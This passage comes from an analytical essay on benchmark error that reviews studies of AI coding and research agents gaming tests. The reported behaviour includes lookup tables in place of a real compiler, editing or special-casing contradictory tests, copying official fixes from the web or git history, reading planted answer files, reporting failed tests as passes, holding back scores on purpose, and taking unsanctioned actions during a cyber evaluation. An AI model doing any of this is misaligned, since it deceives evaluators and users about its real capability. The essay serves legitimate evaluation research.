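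Zhao and colleagues also varied the search strategy, the program that decides which version of the code the agent develops next. AIDE branches from the version with the best visible score. Linear keeps revising the latest version. Autoresearch also revises in a single line but retains the best-scoring version so far. The results do not favour any of them. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest with AIDE.

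Even with more search, the typical gap stayed above zero throughout. It grew late in the run in several settings, though it was flatter under Autoresearch. The severe gaps persisted and often grew.

A run on the C compiler task shows how this can happen. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote a program that looked up those outputs instead of compiling anything. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE chose it for its higher visible score. A shorter run might have ended with the genuine compiler, which would have had a lower score and a much smaller upward error.

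An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, measured the effect of run length more directly. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The share of tasks on which the kernel became faster in isolation but did not speed up a realistic training job rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Exploitation may not explain the whole rise, because some of those kernels may have been faster but too small a part of the job to matter.

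Optimising for a score does not always increase hacking, either. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote a search agent and selected versions by their grades. On 38 kernel problems, hacking declined over successive agents, while the human-designed AIDE hacked on 39% of them. However, the search was over agents, and the grades used to select them came from a separate benchmark.

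### Cheating or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. They argue that the specification already requires the features to work together, so the held-out tests add no new requirements and a genuine solution would pass both sets. But they assume that the agent can write a genuine solution. An honest programmer who could build each feature but not get them to work together would produce the same gap.

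Their own inspection of the code supports this objection. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but failed in combination, or the program mishandled unusual cases. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for a different project, under continuous human supervision, also passed a smaller share of the held-out tests (83.3%) than of the visible ones (97.8%), mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The test suite used to develop it had contained only valid programs.

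A benchmark that scores the visible tests credits a database that fails on ordinary queries, whether the agent cheated or just stopped too early. U depends on whether the agent could have built a working one, and the gap is a poor guide to that. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. Evidently, many of the earlier false passes were on work the agent could do once the tests covered it. That evidence is thin, because the task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points. On the C compiler, the same change widened the gap by 25 points, and some of that work may have been beyond the agents.

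### Do weaker models produce more false passes?

There is a simple reason to expect so. Let α be the chance that an attempt is correct and ε the chance that the grader accepts an incorrect one. If the grader accepts all correct work, the false share of passes is

(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε].

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of how to collect training examples for mathematical reasoning, derives this formula and shows that the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises as α falls. When ε is 3%, this share is 3% for a model that is right half the time and 75% for one that is right on 1 attempt in 100. The share is higher for the weaker model because more of the answers it submits are wrong.

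Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in practice. On both sets of Python problems, when a model was less accurate on a single attempt, a larger share of its solutions that passed the tests were wrong. For some models, the solutions that passed were right less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up. The effect came largely from problems whose tests were poor.

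ε depends on the model as well as the grader, though the formula treats it as a property of the grader alone. Iyengar measured the share of each model's wrong answers that passed the original HumanEval tests. This share ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and rose with accuracy almost without exception across 17 models.

These findings are compatible, but they lead to different conclusions about U. If the weak model is right on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 90%, Iyengar's two rates imply that, in 100 attempts, the weak model gets 1.4 false passes from its 90 wrong answers and the strong model gets 3.1 from its 10. False passes make up 12% of the weak model's passes and 3% of the strong model's, but U is a share of all tasks, so the number of false passes matters more than their share among passes. With one attempt per task, the strong model could well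 have the larger upward error. More attempts would tend to reverse this, because the weak model has many more unsolved tasks to retry.

Whether a model counts as weak also depends on its skill at the subject being tested. Wang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower false share than the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B on hard competition problems, because the larger model more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

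In SpecBench, the gap between visible and held-out scores shrinks as a model's score on a general knowledge test rises. This is partly arithmetic. All the models pass nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly 100 minus the held-out score, and a model that programs less well must have a larger one. The result shows that the visible score had stopped measuring ability, but it is weaker evidence about which models are more inclined to cheat. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests, found more cheating by stronger models.

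### Difficulty as a shared cause

Honest work seldom succeeds for a weak model on an ordinary task or a strong model on a very hard one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low chance of honest success leads models to cheat. They gave models text games and a simulated file system with planted shortcuts, such as a file containing the answer or source code with an exploitable bug. Software recorded each use of a shortcut, so nobody had to judge from the logs whether a model had cheated.

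Five models played three single-player games at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word, the limit fell from six guesses to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of disks rose from three to seven. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games, but the individual figures are noisy because each combination had only ten runs.

A larger budget may not always lower D while raising U, because a tight budget can make both errors worse if it limits legitimate work more than shortcuts. In the Wordle example, reducing the number of guesses hides some of a model's skill at the game, which raises D. It also made hacking more common, which can raise U. Looking through the files did not count as a turn, so having fewer guesses limited honest play but not the shortcut.

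Three models that played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, often needed several games to find the shortcut and then almost always used it again. Two other models never hacked in this setting. The three models' behavior breaks the worked example's assumption that every attempt has the same odds. If a model finds a shortcut on its fifth attempt and keeps using it, the false share rises within a single task as well as over the whole test.

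Pressuring models by telling them they would be punished for losing, or replaced by another model, barely changed how often they hacked, though Claude and Gemini hacked somewhat less under more pressure. Forbidding hacks made them less common but did not eliminate them.

Actual failure may matter more than warnings about it. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They used the difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story to measure how badly a task seems to be going. The measure rose with the number of failed tests reported in a message, levelling off at around ten. In one model, Qwen3.6-27B, it also rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible coding task, but hardly rose in runs without cheating.

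The researchers then altered this activity directly. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, moderately reducing the activity cut the rate to 39%, and the model spent longer on honest fixes. A very large reduction ended the cheating, but the model then often reported failed tests as passes. On another task, increasing the activity raised cheating from 41% to 87%. This is good evidence of a causal link in Qwen. The pattern was weaker in Gemma, and in GPT-OSS the measure was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Where the link holds, a longer run on a task the model can't solve gives it more chances to find a shortcut, and each failure also makes it more likely to take one.

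Difficulty affects D differently than U. On very easy tasks, both errors are small. Near the limit of a model's ability, where it succeeds on some attempts and not others, a short test misses much of what the model can do, so D is large. Well beyond that limit, there is no capability to miss, so D is zero, leaving only U. Replacing easy tasks with moderately hard ones can therefore increase both errors, while replacing moderately hard tasks with very hard ones reduces D and may keep increasing U.

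### Why a hack rate is not U

A hack adds nothing to U if it fails, or if the model could have passed anyway. Roth and colleagues found that reading a planted answer reliably helped models win, while exploiting a planted bug often did not. Some models may have opened the files just to explore. The published rate counts runs with at least one hack, even if the other games in the run had none.

For OpenAI's o3, the two quantities could be far apart. It hacked in 29.1% of its runs on games with a hidden answer, and won 74% of the games in which it did not hack. Each run had three games, so it hacked in between 10% and 29% of games. Suppose every hack led to a win. If the hacked games were no harder than the others, o3 would have won about three quarters of them without hacking, and U would be only 3 to 8 points. If it hacked only in games that it would have lost, U could be as high as 29 points.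 The link between hacking and difficulty suggests that 3 to 8 points is too low.

On very long tasks, the hack rate can be high while U is zero. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes software projects that take agents many hours, which gives them plenty of time to inspect the tests and plan an exploit. Some exploit attempts took more than 30 steps. An audit found at least one attempted exploit on 15 of 20 tasks, but no exploit earned a reward.

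Difficulty can raise U only if the task also has a usable shortcut. In Roth and colleagues' games, hacking fell as they buried the answer deeper in the file system. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found hacking in 82.5% of judgments on a task where the same entities appeared in the training and test data. It found hacking in only 16.3% on a classification task with no signal to learn, where honest work could achieve very little.

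## Access to tests, feedback and the web

Shortcuts often come from something the evaluator supplied for a good reason. CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models, used to let agents go online while they worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source programs. The agents needed the connection to install software, and without it some would have failed tasks they could do. But newer versions of the same programs, with the bugs fixed, were online too, and OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks after reading the fixed code.

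AISI gives agents even more freedom. According to its *Incident Report*, it runs cybersecurity tests with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled, to see what the models can do. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that every gain in realism also creates a way to raise the score without the capability being tested. A test that gives an agent a whole computer to work on measures more than a list of questions does, but the agent may find the grader's files on it. Live feedback lets an agent correct its mistakes, but enough feedback can reveal the answer. The layout of the data can also reveal part of the answer. In one example they constructed, the task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others,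 and the program that generated the data listed causes before effects. Looking for causes only among the earlier variables raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, without any analysis of the direction of causation.

Shortcuts like this are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested three models on 1,860 tasks, telling them to find a way to cheat without showing them the grading code. The models succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and on 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of command-line work. These figures measure how often models can find a shortcut when told to look for one. Measuring how often they take one without being told to, and the drawbacks of stopping them, requires a different kind of test.

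### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. They took 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and a larger set of bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model change the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong, so a function that should return 2 for some input now has to return 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. The agent is instructed to follow the written description over the tests. A correct program therefore fails, so nobody has to judge from the logs whether a pass was honest.

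Quality checks left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version, but some of the changed tests were still faulty. In one check, Zhong and colleagues ran the official fix and the unrepaired program against the new tests, and dropped a task if either passed. This check cannot detect a broken test file, because every program fails it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changed test file would not compile or had a similar defect. Such tasks could lower the measured cheating rate, because a program with a special case for the wrong test still fails if the file doesn't compile. They could also raise it, because a model that repairs the file in good faith is counted as cheating.

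The study tested eight models: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and the open model Qwen3-Coder. The models could read and edit the tests, though they were instructed not to edit them, and they could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

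On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs included a special case for the exact input in the test. GPT-5 once replaced an error code with an object that compared as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory checks both passed. Other programs counted how often the test had called them and returned a different result the second time.

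### Changes that affect both errors

Zhong and colleagues then varied the set-up and ran both the original and the impossible benchmarks. This is about the closest the published evidence comes to showing how both errors respond to the same change.

| Change to the set-up | Ordinary pass rate | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Several submissions instead of one (average of all models, SWE-bench) | 80% → 83% | 33% → 38% |
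| Fuller set of tools (SWE-bench) | Rises | Rises |
| Tests hidden instead of open (SWE-bench) | Falls | Falls to near zero |
| Strictest prompt instead of loose ones (GPT-5, LiveCodeBench) | No significant change | Over 85% → 1% |
| Option to stop and flag the task (GPT-5, SWE-bench) | Falls slightly | 54% → 9% |

In the first row, allowing several submissions raises performance by 3 points and the cheating rate by 5, but the two increases are not directly comparable. The cheating rate applies only to tasks that the model cannot pass honestly, and those are a minority of the original benchmark. Suppose a model passes a share p of the original tasks honestly and cheats on the rest with the same success rate as on the impossible tasks. With one submission, 0.80 = p + 0.33(1 − p), so p is 70% and the other 10 points are false passes. With several submissions, 0.83 = p + 0.38(1 − p), so p is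 73%. On these assumptions, the extra submissions added about 2.4 points of honest passes and 0.6 points of upward error.

The errors move in opposite directions here, but D changes about four times as much as U. The true rise in U may be even smaller, because the tasks the models can't do honestly are the hard ones, and the models cheated less on the impossible versions of harder tasks.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that feedback encourages cheating because models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. More recent data from *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which ran three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench, cast some doubt on this. In 16 of 55 cases of cheating, the first version of the program, written before any test run, already contained a special case for the test's wrong answer. Runs with cheating did not have longer streaks of failed tests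 than runs without. These agents could open the test file and see the wrong answer, so access to the tests may have mattered more than being told that they had failed.

Ordinary performance fell when the tests were hidden. This suggests that D rose, because a test can settle a detail that the description leaves open. But some passes with open tests may have been cheats, and losing those would lower U instead. Zhong and colleagues read some of the suspicious runs on the original benchmarks and found cheating. Their read-only condition, in which agents could see the tests but any edits to them were undone before grading, helps to separate the two explanations. Ordinary performance recovered, so most of the loss under hidden tests came from missing information rather than from blocked edits. Read-only access did a lot to stop cheating by Opus 4.1, which mainly edited the tests, but the other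 models could still write special cases or redefine comparisons.

On SWE-bench, better tools raised both ordinary performance and cheating. On the LiveCodeBench problems, which fit in a single file, most models cheated more with the fuller tools even when their ordinary pass rate fell. More access can thus worsen both the errors that raise scores and those that lower them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models are more inclined to cheat when they have tools because developers mostly train them in such settings.

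### Instructions that affect only one error

The effects of the prompt and the stop option are the best evidence that an evaluator can reduce U without increasing D. The loosest of the four prompts told the model to implement the function and pass all tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape the code around the tests. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from as much as 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. None of the prompts made a significant difference on the original problems, though with only about 100 problems, a loss of a few points could go unnoticed.

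Replacing the loose prompt with the strict one had less effect on SWE-bench, where it reduced GPT-5's cheating from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The stop option worked better there, at least for OpenAI's models. It let an agent that found an error in the task end the run by submitting a set phrase asking for human help. o3's cheating fell from 49% to 12%, and GPT-5's fell by a similar amount, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option adds slightly to D, since a model may give up on a task it could have finished.

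Ghosh found an even simpler fix for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cheated on 22 of 60 one-off problems. With one added sentence telling it not to write special cases for tests, the model cheated on one and passed as many of the original problems as before.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *BAITBENCH*, where the shortcuts lie in the data of machine-learning tasks, a rule against leakage and similar faults cut cheating by only 6.2 percentage points, from about 60%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more with the rule than without it.

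The difference may be in how precisely the instruction describes the shortcut. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put the official solution and tests for each Terminal-Bench task in a folder the agent could find, with a note describing the contents. They gave five agents increasingly specific warnings.

| Agent's model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "Don't read this folder" |
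|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings, and the figures are the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files. For four of the five models, the vague warning cut that share by roughly half and the exact warning nearly eliminated it. In one run with the exact warning, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it had been told not to read the files but could still execute them. Gemini opened the files more often with the vague warning than with no warning.

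An evaluator can name a shortcut only after finding it. ImpossibleBench's strict prompt could describe the exact defect in the tasks because the researchers had put it there. For an ordinary benchmark, whose loopholes are unknown, the vague warning is the realistic comparison, and it leaves much of U in place.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. This pattern seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that weaker models had a larger gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests.

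The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the benchmarks measure different failures. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured consists mostly of unfinished or careless work, which more capable models produce less often. ImpossibleBench removes that kind of error almost entirely, because careless work won't pass a test that requires the wrong answer, so it mostly measures deliberate fitting to the test.

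Passing an impossible task also takes skill. In the one-off version, every test but one is still correct, so a model that doesn't edit the tests has to solve nearly the whole problem and then add a special case for the incorrect test. A weak model may try to cheat just as often but fail. The benchmark counts only successful attempts, so its cheating rate depends on both a model's willingness to cheat and its ability.

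This would also explain why models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks, whereas in the text games of Roth and colleagues they cheated more as the games got harder. In the games, reading the hidden answer takes the same effort however hard the game is. Zhong and colleagues point out that on SWE-bench, a model may need to understand a large program before it can cheat. Two later studies with ready-made shortcuts fit the pattern in the games. Agents opened the planted folder in Terminal-Bench more often on tasks that took longer to solve. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 tasks and found that more of the models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of their ability.

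Evidence from newer models does not show a simple relationship between a model's strength and how often it cheats. In Ghosh's experiment, the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of impossible problems, compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated on 86% of impossible coding tasks, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas. Four models in the Terminal-Bench study cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of another cheating test, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted folder more often than the other three but had the lowest rate on ImpossibleBench, so a model's rank on one cheating test is evidently a poor guide to its rank on another.

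The largest swings come from an ordinary benchmark. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) checked passing runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, and counted the tasks on which a model had demonstrably cheated. Agents often cheated by finding the official fix in the program's stored history.

| Developer | Older model | Next model | Latest model |
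|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Cheating rises with capability up to the middle column, but the last column breaks that pattern, with a fall from 68% to 0% in a more capable model. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the web and to program histories, so part of each change may come from the set-up. Even so, that fall is hard to explain if capability is the main cause. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI found no clear trend with capability in cybersecurity tests and attributed much of the variation to how developers train their models. That explanation fits these figures better. More capable models have more ways to cheat, but whether they use them depends largely on their training.

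### From cheating rates to the upward error

Luo and colleagues' counts also roughly indicate how much of this cheating inflated the scores. Among the tasks they compared, Fable 5 passed 49 and cheated on 36. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the same 49 and cheated on four. Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 did not pass.

If the two models are about equally capable, roughly 12 of Fable 5's 49 passes were beyond it and belong in U. Its successor passed the other 24 cheated tasks too, at least 20 of them without cheating. By this estimate, two thirds of Fable 5's cheating did nothing for its score. For OpenAI the proportion is higher. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 71 of 104 tasks, and Astra, which cheated on none, passed only eight fewer. But Astra is the stronger model and may have solved some tasks honestly that Sol could not, so eight is probably too low an estimate of Sol's upward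 error. (A task also counted as cheated if any one of several passing runs had cheated, which exaggerates the cheating rate.)

Even if stronger models did cheat more often, U would not have to rise with strength. Suppose a weak model can do 40 of 100 tasks and passes 10% of the rest by cheating, while a strong model can do 80 and passes 30% of the rest by cheating. Both have an upward error of 6 points, because the strong model's rate of cheating is three times as high but there are only a third as many tasks it can't do.

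### Answers on the web

The decision to give a model web access can cause errors in either direction, because the web holds most of what a model would legitimately look up as well as the answers to many benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research with and without search, mainly on medical questions, and checked whether the pages it opened contained both the question and its answer.

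On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level problems, search raised accuracy from 15.4% to 24.8%, or 14 more correct answers. The agent came across an explicit answer to only three of the questions, so most of the gain was legitimate unless the leak detector missed a lot. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions with many copies online, search raised accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%. The agent found the answer to nearly a quarter of these questions and got about 97% of those right, but with ordinary search it also got at least 84% right on most of the remaining questions. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, the leaks added only about 3 of the 15 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% across the six benchmarks they studied.

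In these cases, banning the web would have removed a few points of U and added considerably more to D. Shao and colleagues found the reverse in Frontier Science, a set of research problems that the agent is supposed to solve on its own. An automated audit flagged 67% of 494 passing runs, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. In a subset they labelled by hand, runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. They treat the difference of 0.447 as inflation from access to the answers. The two groups may have differed in other ways too, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

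The two results differ mostly because the tests have different purposes. Looking up a drug interaction is a reasonable way to answer a medical question, so much of what the web adds counts as capability. Copying a derivation doesn't show that a model can produce one itself.

Agents also have to be able to find the answers. CAISI searched its old logs from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, many of which have published write-ups. Only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the more recent and capable models it had tested, solved puzzles by finding the solution online, o3 in one case and GPT-5 in three. CAISI estimates that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified passed by cheating. Attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess the secret string in at least one puzzle, but none succeeded. These figures are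 from 2025, and agents have become much better at searching since then.

### The BrowseComp correction

Some tests require web access. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find online, so evaluators cannot prevent leaks by disconnecting the agent and must find and correct them afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records two such corrections, made in March 2026 after a better detection method revealed unintended solutions the original method had missed.

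| Set-up | Newly flagged | Correct after the correction | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 | 0 (marked wrong, no rerun) | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents working together | 11 | 8 (rerun with the leaks blocked) | 86.81% | 86.57% |

The team of agents had nearly four times as many newly flagged solutions, but both scores fell by 0.24 points because each set-up lost three correct answers. On eight of its 11 flagged problems, the team could still find the answer legitimately after Anthropic blocked the leaks. Those eight passes were false but did not inflate the score. The team's upward error would have looked much larger if it had been measured by counting unintended solutions.

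The single-agent correction may go too far, because Anthropic marked all three solutions wrong without a rerun. If the agent could have solved those problems at the same rate as the team did, about two of the three would have survived a rerun, and the correction added at least as much to D as it removed from U. The team's correction may not go far enough, since a rerun is a second attempt and some of the eight may have been lucky. With so few problems, each effect is at most a fraction of a point.

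These corrections cover only what the first method missed, so they do not show the total effect of leaks on BrowseComp. The team of agents scored 2.84 points higher than the single agent both before and after the correction. If the remaining passes are sound, moving from one agent to several reduced D by nearly 3 points and left U about the same, despite many more encounters with leaked answers.

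### Awareness of being tested

A model that works out that it is taking a test may raise its score by finding the answer key or lower it by holding back. *BAITBENCH* cites a report from Anthropic of a frontier model that located encrypted answer sets, and Anthropic's note on the BrowseComp correction refers readers to a post on evaluation awareness. o3 held back when it reasoned that too high a score would bring a penalty.

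If the same suspicion leads to both responses, D and U will tend to rise together across tests, which is the opposite of what happens when an evaluator adds web access. This mechanism is plausible, but little evidence supports it so far. The known cases come from different models in different tests, and none shows awareness raising both errors in the same model.

Cheating also does not seem to depend on a model's awareness that it is being tested. Only one of Ghosh's 570 transcripts without a monitoring notice contained a remark that the task looked like a test, although Sonnet 5.5 cheated on a fifth of the impossible problems. But the transcripts omitted the models' private reasoning, and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no other text, so they could have suspected a test without the transcripts showing it.

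Telling a model that its work will be reviewed or recorded has a clearer effect. On the 60 problems where Sonnet had cheated 22 times, telling it that an AI reviewer would read the transcript cut the number to eight. Telling it that a person would review the work cut the number to six, as did telling it only that the session was recorded. Honest passes did not change. Sonnet passed 29 of 30 original problems both with and without the AI reviewer notice, so any increase in D was too small to show up in 30 problems that were already easy for it.

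## Strict grading, lenient grading and memorised solutions

Cheating exploits a weakness in the grader, but a weak grader also misjudges honest work, accepting some bad answers and rejecting some good ones. Evaluators can usually make a grader stricter or more lenient, which changes both kinds of mistake at once.

Let p be the share of a model's submitted work that is good, a the share of bad work that the grader accepts (the false-pass rate), and b the share of good work that it rejects (the false-fail rate). The letters a and b had other meanings in the formula for repeated attempts. The grader accepts 1 − b of the good work and a of the bad work, so the recorded pass rate is

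q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Subtracting p gives the net grading error:

q − p = (1 − p)a − pb.

If the model does good work on exactly the tasks within its capability, then p equals C, the upward error U is (1 − p)a, and the downward error D is pb.

Even with the same grader, the net error depends on how often the model is right, because only wrong answers can be falsely passed and only right ones falsely failed. The two errors cancel only when p = a/(a + b), where p is the share of the model's answers that are right, a is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, and b is the share of right answers it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a language model grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its errors cancel for a model that is right 75% of the time, but it overrates every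 weaker model and underrates every stronger one. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 54%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%, so a true gap of 55 points shrinks to 33.

### Working back to the true rate

An evaluator who knows a and b can reverse the calculation. Multiplying out the first formula gives q = a + p(1 − a − b), and therefore

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For Lee and colleagues' grader, a recorded score of 54% becomes (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60, or 40%. A recorded score of 30% becomes zero, because a model with no right answers would get that score.

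*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The rapid test misses about 5.9% of infections and gives a false positive for about 3.1% of people without the virus. The corrected rate is 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. But the standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

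The correction fails when a + b = 1, because the grader then accepts bad work as often as good work and q is the same whatever the model can do. Near that point, the formula divides by a very small number, which magnifies errors in q and a. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting 1 − a − b, known as Youden's J, alongside any corrected score. When Mistral Large graded another model's answers to biology questions, J was 0.09. At that value, a 1-point error in the recorded pass rate becomes an 11-point error in the corrected one.

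The formula can also give an impossible negative rate. This happens when q is less than a, either because the assumed a is wrong for this set of work or because chance has pushed q down. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) looked for defects in an agent's conversations with customers. It flagged none in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the correction can't recover defects when a judge reports none.

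Even good estimates of a and b may not apply to the next model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good work changes, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. But those rates can depend on whose work the grader is judging, as with the GPT-4o judge that accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs. On biology answers, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores on these questions using the grader's error rates for only one of them, the correction could confidently rank the worse model first. In simulations, a large enough difference in J between two models made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

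As with any correction for grading, the part of D that comes from a poor set-up remains.

### Moving the pass mark

Suppose a grader gives each piece of work a numerical score and accepts everything above a pass mark. On average, good work scores 2 and bad work scores 0. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the work is good, so the true pass rate is 50%.

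| Pass mark | D | U | Recorded pass rate | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 25.0 | 73.9% | +23.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 62.1% | +12.1 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 37.9% | −12.1 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 1.1 | 26.1% | −23.9 |

At a pass mark of 1, the grader accepts 15.9% of bad work and rejects 15.9% of good work, and the errors cancel. If the pass mark is lowered to 0.5, it accepts 30.9% of bad work and rejects 6.7% of good work, which makes the score 12.1 points too high.

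Changing the pass mark therefore lowers one error and raises the other. If an evaluator doesn't know how strict the grader is, and thinks pass marks of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are equally likely, the correlation between D and U is −0.96. That is close to the worst case if they hope the errors will cancel.

A pass mark of 1 gives zero net error only when half of the work is good. For a weaker model with 20% good work, the same grader makes U 12.7 points and D 3.2, so the score is 9.5 points too high. The errors would cancel at a pass mark of about 1.45. For a stronger model with 80% good work, the score at a pass mark of 1 is 9.5 points too low. An evaluator who tuned the pass mark on one model and then tested a better one would miss part of the improvement.

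An evaluator can reduce both errors together, but only by making good and bad work easier to tell apart. Suppose more careful checks halve the standard deviation of the scores to 0.5. At a pass mark of 1, the grader then fails 2.3% of good work and passes 2.3% of bad work. With half the work good, D and U each fall from 7.9 points to 1.1. For the model with 20% good work, the net error falls from 9.5 points to 1.4.

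The net error alone doesn't show how good a grader is, because false positives and false negatives offset each other. The judge of catalogue items made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 mistakes changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. The judge is therefore acceptable for estimating a rate, but not for deciding which individual items are wrong.

Programming benchmarks usually have no numerical pass mark, but an evaluator can make the tests more or less demanding. A new test that checks something the task requires will mostly fail bad work, which improves the grader. A test of an incidental detail, such as the name of an internal function, fails good and bad work alike, which only makes the grader stricter.

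### The same trade-off in medical tests

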